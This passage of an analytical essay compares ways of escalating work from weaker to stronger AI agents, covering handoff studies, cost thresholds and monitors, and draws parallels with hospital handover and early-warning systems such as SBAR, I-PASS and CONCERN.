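Some of the damage is in the files, because even when the stronger model inherited them without the record, it repaired fewer bugs than it would have after a restart. The drop was about seven percentage points for Claude and four for GPT. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, gives some idea of how mistakes carry forward. Agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one, though part of that difference must come from some tasks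 being harder at every step.

Later handoffs recovered less. Between the first three switch points and the last four, the share recovered with the full record fell from 57% to 39% for Claude and from 44% to 30% for GPT. With only the file changes, it fell from 69% to 60% for Claude and from 87% to 82% for GPT. An operator who can't get agents to hand off earlier can therefore reduce the harm from late handoffs by passing on only the file changes.

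Escalation was more worthwhile on the hardest bugs, which would take a person more than an hour. Opus recovered 65% to 74% of the gap when it received a summary or only the files, and these handoffs cost less than using Opus from the start. Perhaps Haiku's early work is more useful on a long task. When Opus received the full record, it still recovered only 47% and cost more than using Opus from the start. There were only about 24 of these bugs at each switch point, so Ganz and colleagues call this result exploratory.

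The full record also did less harm in other kinds of work. In one test, a user revealed the requirements one at a time, so the weaker model couldn't have finished the task before the handoff. Opus recovered 86% of the gap and cost less than using Opus throughout. In web research, Sol recovered 96% of the gap, probably because an agent can drop a bad search more easily than undo a bad change to code. But the handoff cost more than restarting, because Luna's searches saved Sol only three steps.

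### Starting with the stronger model

Ganz and colleagues also had the stronger model start and the weaker one finish. With the full record, Haiku repaired 65.6% of the bugs, up from 54.6% alone, and the cost rose only from $0.41 to $0.51. Luna repaired 81.0%, up from 63.6% alone. The record helped in this setup, since the repair rates fell to 60.9% and 75.4% without it.

Anchoring could explain both directions. A model that stays close to an inherited diagnosis does better if that diagnosis is better than the one it would have made, and worse if it isn't. The weaker model may also need the record to understand changes it couldn't have made itself. Without it, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps as it did with a summary from Opus, and Luna took twice as many as with one from Sol.

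In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both directions with other models. Their weaker model was Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a local computer. They switched models 30% or 75% of the way through the first model's earlier run on the same task. The second model received the full record either directly or as a log file it could search with ordinary commands. The table shows the results on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, when Qwen went first. Qwen alone solved 29.2% of the tasks.

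| What the stronger model received | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handoff (stronger model alone) | 61.1%, $3.16 | 73.5%, $4.73 | 68.1%, $5.32 |
| Full record at 30% | 51.3%, $4.04 | 47.8%, $7.77 | 73.5%, $6.20 |
| Log file at 30% | 62.8%, $2.93 | 62.0%, $4.45 | 70.8%, $5.00 |
| Full record at 75% | 38.9%, $2.61 | 37.2%, $5.76 | 58.4%, $8.84 |
| Log file at 75% | 53.1%, $1.87 | 50.4%, $2.52 | 67.3%, $5.74 |

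These results mostly agree with those of Ganz and colleagues. Supervisors solved fewer tasks when they took over later, and across two benchmarks, giving them the log file worked at least as well as giving them the full record in 11 of 12 comparisons. A log file may work better because the supervisor reads only what it needs, or because the log is plainly somebody else's work.

But the results from some of the early handoffs conflict with the first study. With the log file, Sol and GLM solved slightly more tasks than alone, at slightly lower cost, though the savings depend on counting Qwen as free. With the full record, Sol also solved more than alone, at a higher cost, while GLM solved fewer. The scores are also noisy. GLM alone solved 61.1% of the tasks in these tests and 69.0% in another set of runs, apparently at the same setting.

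Li and colleagues conclude that starting with the stronger model is usually better. When Kimi, the stronger model, started and Qwen took over at 30% with the full record, they solved 69.9% of tasks at $1.11 each. When Qwen started and Kimi took over at 30% with a log file, they solved 62.0% at $4.45 each. Qwen evidently benefited far more from Kimi's early work than Kimi did from Qwen's.

The AgentBaton system therefore only hands tasks down, from a stronger model to a weaker one. A small model checks the record after each step. It triggers a handoff once there is a working draft, a real test has given some feedback on it, and the remaining work is mainly local repair or checking. Across 11 pairs of models, this cut costs by an average of 65.9%. In 12 of 22 comparisons, the success rate changed by less than 5% of its original level.

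The stronger models were poor at deciding for themselves when to hand over. Li and colleagues told them to do it once the work was ready, but Kimi never did, GLM did on 6 of the 113 tasks, and Sol did on all 113.

If the stronger model starts every task, the operator pays for it even on tasks the weaker model could have finished alone. Starting with the stronger model makes most sense when there are few such tasks, as on DeepSWE, where Qwen fails 71% of the time.

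### When the subordinate keeps control

When the stronger model gives advice instead of taking over, it doesn't have to continue the weaker model's work. It may still be anchored by the weaker model's wrong diagnosis if it reads the whole record, as Anthropic's advisor does. The weaker model then has to understand the advice and carry it out.

*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) breaks a similar process into four stages: the agent must be shown its error, act on it, make a repair that works, and still reach a correct final result. If each stage succeeded 80% of the time, 41% of errors would end in a correct result.

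In a study of automatic error messages, the point where recovery failed varied with the task. On one set of coding tasks, a small Qwen model received an error message in 70% to 76% of runs but repaired at most 2% of the errors, because the messages didn't point to a fix. On spreadsheets, it repaired about two thirds of the errors it responded to, but only about a fifth of those runs ended correctly, because the rest of the workbook was often wrong too.

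A good advisor can explain what to change, so advice should do better than an error message on the coding tasks. The spreadsheet problem is harder to avoid, because advice about one mistake doesn't prevent the next. Giving the task to a stronger model rescued more failures than any other remedy that Jin and colleagues tried. Advice is therefore most promising when the subordinate needs only one good idea, and takeover is most promising when the subordinate would otherwise keep making mistakes.

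### How doctors hand over a case

A resident who phones an attending has to choose what to pass on. Many hospitals teach a structure called SBAR: situation, background, assessment and recommendation. The resident might say that a patient's breathing has worsened since midnight (situation), that the patient came in with a chest infection and hasn't responded to treatment (background), that there may be fluid on the lungs (assessment), and that the attending should come in (recommendation).

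SBAR separates the facts from the caller's interpretation, whereas an agent's raw record mixes them. The attending still hears the resident's diagnosis, however, and may be anchored by it. One attending in Kennedy and colleagues' study avoided this by going back to examine a man with terrible blood gases instead of relying on the team's account. A model that receives the files without the record is in a similar position.

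Real calls often lack much simpler information. Davies and Enemo-Okonkwo (2021), in *The quality of handover on an inpatient psychiatric unit*, recorded what ward staff told the on-call doctor in 68 phone calls. The callers gave the patient's name in 49% of calls and the ID number in 10%.

Trainees leave things out in person too. When researchers compared 157 spoken case presentations in one intensive care unit with the patients' electronic records, every presentation had omissions, and 42% of the data was missing overall. The rest of the team supplied only about 4% more. Some omissions are reasonable, since listeners don't need every normal result, but they can't easily tell when something important is missing.

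The best-known evidence that structure helps comes from handoffs between doctors. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied residents at nine hospitals who handed patients over to one another at shift changes. The residents learned a structure called I-PASS, which *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* also describes. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

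After the programme began, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 events. Handoffs took no longer than before. The Hospitalist (2015) notes that a before-and-after comparison can't prove the programme caused the improvement. But unpreventable harm hardly changed, which counts against the idea that the hospitals just recorded fewer problems the second time. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the handoff structure may explain only part of the improvement.

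The residents in this study were passing patients to colleagues with similar training, not calling for help, so a closer comparison is with agents of similar ability. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points while it was repairing bugs and had one of three comparable models continue. With the full record, these models succeeded 6 to 15 percentage points more often than with the files alone, and took less than half as many steps.

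Ganz and colleagues found the opposite when a much stronger model took over. One explanation is that a record helps unless the receiver would have done much better without it. The instructions may also explain the difference, because KC and Budathoki told the successor to treat the record as historical evidence and to check the files before relying on it. If such a warning also worked for stronger models, an operator could pass on the record with less risk of anchoring.

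### Tasks that neither can do

Even a perfect handoff doesn't help if the supervisor can't do the task. In Shaikh's test with two Qwen coding models, the weaker one failed 97 of 257 problems, and the stronger one solved only 54 of those. Both failed the other 43, so even with perfectly timed calls the system could solve at most 214 problems, or 83.3%.

The stronger model's overall success rate of 81% therefore overstates the value of a call. It solved about 96% of the problems that the weaker model could solve alone, where a call adds nothing, but 56% of the problems that the weaker model couldn't.

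Suppose an error costs 1 and a call costs γ. Let p be the weaker model's chance of success, a the stronger model's chance on problems the weaker one would fail, and b its chance on the rest. A call rescues a failure with probability a × (1 − p) and spoils a success with probability (1 − b) × p. It is worth making when the difference between the two is greater than γ, or

p < (a − γ) / (a + 1 − b)

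With Shaikh's figures, a is 0.56 and b is 0.96. If a call costs 0.15, the threshold is 68%, compared with 66% under the earlier formula, which used the overall rate of 81%. So when calls are cheap, shared failures hardly affect the decision. If a call costs 0.5, the threshold is 10%, compared with 31% under the earlier formula. If a call costs more than 0.56, it is never worth making, even on a problem the weaker model is certain to fail.

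Shared failures also make some missed calls harmless. If the weaker model never called about the 43 problems that both models fail, it would miss 44% of its needed calls, but the two models would still solve the same number of problems.

The 43 problems may be an unusually large or small share, because the share depends on the models and the work. In *Multi-step SWE*, 38 of the 69 tasks went unsolved by every model in all four of its attempts. Jin and colleagues tried several remedies on failed tasks, including a stronger model, and in 59.7% of their comparisons no remedy worked.

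Some of the 54 rescues may not have needed a stronger model. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) gave models from the same Qwen family up to 50 attempts at each problem. On three tests, the share of problems each model solved at least once differed by only 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points between the smallest and largest models. The larger models mainly solved the same problems more reliably.

A small model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten. If good tests can pick out the right answer, retrying may be cheaper than calling a stronger model. Without such tests, nobody knows which of the ten answers to keep, and the stronger model's greater reliability is worth paying for.

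Models can also give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. A more capable supervisor makes fewer mistakes, but when it shares the subordinate's mistake, its agreement looks like confirmation.

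Doctors face the same limit. In Friedman's experiment, faculty physicians correctly diagnosed only slightly more of the difficult cases than residents did, so consulting one might have helped residents with only a few cases. Ordering the missing scan or biopsy would probably have helped more.

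## Combining the subordinate's own call with outside triggers

Many hospitals already use both kinds of trigger. Staff must call the emergency team when a patient's vital signs cross a set limit, but they may also call because they are worried, for example by a patient's colour, even if every reading is normal.

Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, examined 4,634 calls to the emergency team at a private hospital in São Paulo:

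| Recorded reason for the call | Share of calls | Patient went to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal signs only | 34% | 50% |
| Worry and abnormal signs | 39% | 37% |
| Worry only | 27% | 40% |

By these figures, about 1,960 calls ended in a move to intensive care. Worry was the only recorded reason for about 26% of those calls, and abnormal signs were the only reason for about 40%. If the hospital had ignored worry, the team would have missed the patients flagged only by worry or reached them later, once their signs became abnormal.

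Gentil and colleagues suggest that calls based on worry may prevent some moves to intensive care, because nurses make these calls earlier. But the patients with normal vital signs may just have been less ill. The data also cover only patients for whom somebody called, so they can't show how many got worse without worrying anyone.

Other researchers have tried to turn nurses' worry into a score. The Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score lists signs that tend to worry nurses, such as laboured breathing and cold skin. Sebat, Sebat and colleagues (2026) report in *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* that it has improved the identification of patients at risk. They tested eight similar signs in 4,581 patients at a Californian hospital, all of whom the emergency team had already come to see. The signs predicted death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.79,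 compared with 0.70 for NEWS, the original version of the British warning score.

This comparison favours the bedside signs, because Sebat and colleagues chose and weighted them using the same patients. It was also harder to separate these patients by NEWS, since 93% of them scored 5 or more. Two of the eight signs, extra oxygen and an altered mental state, already count towards NEWS. Sebat and colleagues didn't test the signs and the score together, so the study doesn't show how much either adds to the other.

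### Worry that shows in the record

A worried nurse may not call anyone, so CONCERN, a warning system from Columbia University and its partners, looks for signs of worry in nurses' behaviour. Nurses note their concerns throughout the electronic record, but colleagues rarely look at these notes, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. With paper charts, a nurse could flag a concern by circling a value in red or putting a coloured sheet at the front.

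*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system works. A statistical model scores each patient based on how often nurses have measured vital signs, commented on them and written notes over the past 12 hours. It also uses what the notes say and whether nurses gave drugs prescribed for use as needed or withheld any drug. The score appears as a coloured icon beside the patient's name. The developers set the thresholds so that 2% to 3% of patients would have a red icon and 20% to 25% a yellow one.

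Suppose a nurse normally checks a patient every four hours. When the patient seems slightly vague, the nurse starts checking every hour, adds two comments and holds back a blood pressure tablet. Every reading is normal, so the patient's NEWS2 total stays at zero, but the CONCERN icon may turn yellow. In tests on old records, CONCERN predicted deterioration about as well as a standard score based on vital signs, but 42 hours earlier.

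Rossetti's team then ran a year-long trial that randomised wards, some of them intensive care units. Doctors and nurses on half the wards saw the icons, and the rest gave usual care. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays on 74 wards, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*. On the wards with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% on the others, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. The trial's main estimate was a 35.6% lower risk of death.

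Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that patients on the CONCERN wards were also about 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care and had a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. The researchers first reported that hospital stays were 11.2% shorter, but in 2026 they corrected this to about 4%, according to Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*.

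If staff acted earlier, one would expect more moves to intensive care and fewer deaths. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* summarises two follow-up analyses that provide weaker evidence that staff did so. One found that among 1,013 patients who had unplanned moves to intensive care, those from CONCERN wards were less likely to die. But if the icon prompts doctors to move patients who are less ill, the death rate among moved patients will fall even if the move helps nobody. The other found that patients with sepsis were more likely to survive if they were moved sooner after their score rose, but it included only 54 patients.

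The CONCERN trial's main result is still the best evidence that a warning system on hospital wards can save lives, because the trial was randomised and large. Yin and colleagues combined six other randomised trials of surveillance systems, with 13,716 observations, and found no clear effect on deaths for any type of system. They left CONCERN out, apparently because its results mix ordinary wards with intensive care. A fall of more than a third in the risk of death is a surprisingly large effect for a coloured icon that nobody has to act on. Another randomised trial would be valuable, since the current follow-up at five health systems is observational.

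CONCERN combines the two kinds of trigger. The nurse judges that something is wrong, but a program delivers the warning, so the nurse doesn't have to phone a doctor, defend a vague feeling or risk looking foolish.

The program can't help much when the nurse notices nothing, because a nurse who thinks a patient is fine will make only the usual checks. Heavy workloads could also skew its results, since a nurse with too many patients may record less about all of them. An alarm based on vital signs doesn't depend on the nurse's worry, though somebody still has to take the readings. A 2026 study listed by Columbia University combined nurses' recording patterns and patients' clinical values in one model and found potential value in using both.

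Some monitors for AI agents are hybrids too. TACIT-Switch, for example, responds when an agent repeats itself or is unsure of its next action. Like CONCERN, it can bring in help for a struggling subordinate that hasn't asked for it, but it is much less useful when the subordinate is confidently wrong.

### Calls from patients and relatives

A patient or relative may notice a change that staff and alarms have missed. In England, Martha's Rule lets anyone worried about a patient, including family members, ask for an urgent review. It was introduced after 13-year-old Martha Mills died of sepsis when staff failed to act on her family's concerns.

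Similar schemes have existed in other countries for years. *Patient and family-initiated escalation of care* (McKinney, Fitzsimons and colleagues, 2019) reports that relatives' calls identified some patients whom staff had missed, some of whom then moved to units with closer care. The schemes added little to hospital staff's work, although staff had worried about a flood of unnecessary calls. That could be because families call only when they need to, or because they are reluctant to call at all. Two earlier reviews found the evidence too poor to show whether these schemes improve patients' health.

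Interviews suggest that reluctance is part of the explanation. *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns* (McKinney, Fitzsimons and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 12 patients, 11 relatives and 32 staff at two hospitals in Ireland and Northern Ireland. Neither hospital had a scheme for families when the interviews took place in 2019.

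Many patients and relatives were afraid of overstepping or adding to the work of a busy ward. Some didn't know they could ask anyone except the nurse on duty, and a few made a formal complaint because they saw no other way to be heard. Others spoke up and felt dismissed, especially when the vital signs were normal. Even nurses and doctors had struggled to get staff to listen when their own relatives were ill. The notes of the 12 patients contained only one concern from a relative.

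So a third party can notice what the subordinate has missed and still hesitate to call, as a resident does. Some interviewees were also nervous about calling a specialist critical care team and would have preferred someone more neutral. Many wanted staff to ask relatives regularly whether they were concerned, and some suggested including the answer in the warning score. Relatives would then only have to answer a question, like an agent that has to assess its progress at every step.

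All 12 patients had warning scores of 7 or more, which already counts as an emergency under NEWS2. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why families hesitate than of how often they notice trouble before an alarm goes off.

### How much a second trigger adds

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, needs help with 100 of them, and calls for help on 60 of those. An outside trigger, tested by itself, also catches 60 of the 100. If the two miss tasks independently, the trigger will catch 60% of the 40 that the agent misses, which adds 24 needed calls for a total of 84.

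But the trigger may miss many of the same tasks as the agent. If it catches only a fifth of the agent's 40 misses, it adds eight needed calls, for a total of 68. It still catches 60 of the 100 by itself, because it also catches 52 of the tasks where the agent would have called anyway. Testing the trigger alone can't distinguish this case from the independent one.

The agent and the trigger also both make unneeded calls. If the agent calls on 5% of the 900 tasks that don't need escalation and the trigger fires on 10% of them, they make 45 and 90 unneeded calls. If the two are independent, they overlap on about 4.5 tasks, so about 131 tasks are escalated unnecessarily.

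| What starts a call | Needed calls made | Calls missed | Unneeded calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| Outside trigger only | 60 | 40 | 90 |
| Either one, independent misses | 84 | 16 | about 131 |
| Either one, trigger catches a fifth of the agent's misses | 68 | 32 | about 131 |
| Only both together, independent misses | 36 | 64 | about 5 |

Adding the outside trigger to the agent's own calls creates about 86 more unneeded calls. If the agent and the trigger miss cases independently, the trigger adds about 110 calls in total and prevents at most 24 failures, so it is worthwhile if a failure is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a call. If the trigger adds only eight needed calls, a failure has to be nearly 12 times as bad. Both thresholds double if the supervisor can rescue only half of the tasks.

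The operator should also consider making the agent call more readily instead of adding an outside trigger. If a higher escalation threshold led the agent to make 68 needed calls and 100 unneeded ones, it would match the overlapping trigger's needed calls with fewer unneeded ones. But no threshold catches confident mistakes, so an outside trigger may be the only option for those.

These sums assume that the agent behaves the same with or without the trigger. The relatives who felt dismissed found that a normal score can reassure ward staff. Suppose an agent that knows about the trigger becomes less careful and calls for help on only 45 of the 100 tasks. Even if the misses are independent, the total is then 45 + 0.6 × 55 = 78, not 84. A trigger can also make calls more likely, since some nurses treat a high score as permission to call.

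### Evidence that the agent's confidence doesn't affect

The outside trigger should therefore be good at catching the failures that the agent misses, which is easier if it uses evidence that the agent's confidence doesn't affect. If an agent confidently blames the wrong function for a bug, a monitor will get nothing useful from the agent's stated confidence and will find a plausible argument for the wrong diagnosis in its reasoning. Even a passing test is poor evidence if the agent wrote it, because the test may check only what the agent chose to fix.

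A test that somebody wrote before the agent started is better, because if it reproduces the original fault, it will keep failing until the fault is fixed, however sure the agent is. The operator's program should run it automatically, because a confident agent may see no need to, just as a resident who suspects nothing may never order a blood test.

A second model can also help if it works from the original task without seeing the first one's reasoning. The program can then escalate when their answers disagree. But models often make the same mistakes, so this check will miss some of the most confident errors. Before relying on a second model, an operator should count how often it gave a different answer on tasks the first one got wrong without escalating.

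A useful trigger has to respond to real signs of failure as well as being independent of the agent. A trigger that fires at random on 60% of tasks is independent, and it would catch 24 of the agent's 40 misses on average. But it would also fire on about 540 of the 900 easy tasks.

### Comparisons on AI agents

Few experiments on AI agents compare the two kinds of trigger, and even fewer combine them. Anthropic's tests of its advisor tool come closest. Haiku 4.5 could already choose when to consult the advisor, and the stricter prompt added a checkpoint rule. This prompt helped on coding but not on browsing. It also contained other instructions, so the results don't isolate the rule's effect.

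The AgentBaton experiments also let models decide when to hand over work, but only when passing it down to a weaker model. Two of the three strong models seemed to follow a fixed habit instead of judging each task. An agent could have equally fixed habits about asking for help, but these results don't show that it would.

Lei and Huang compared TACIT-Switch with other monitors, but not with a small model that could ask for help. None of these experiments measured how many of an agent's missed escalations an outside trigger would have caught, which accounts for the difference between 84 and 68 in the example above.

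An operator could measure how many missed calls a monitor would catch by running it silently, much as early trials of hospital alarms hid some alarms from staff. The executor would work and call the supervisor as usual, while the monitor only recorded when it would have stepped in. If the executor failed 50 tasks without calling and the monitor had flagged 10 of them, the monitor would have caught a fifth of the missed calls. The operator could also use these records to count the successful runs the monitor would have interrupted.

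Silent running can't show whether those calls would have helped. To find out, the operator would have to repeat the tasks with the executor's own calls, with the monitor's, and with both. Using both will usually mean more calls, so a fair test would also need a fourth condition that adds the same number of extra calls to the executor's own, but at random moments.
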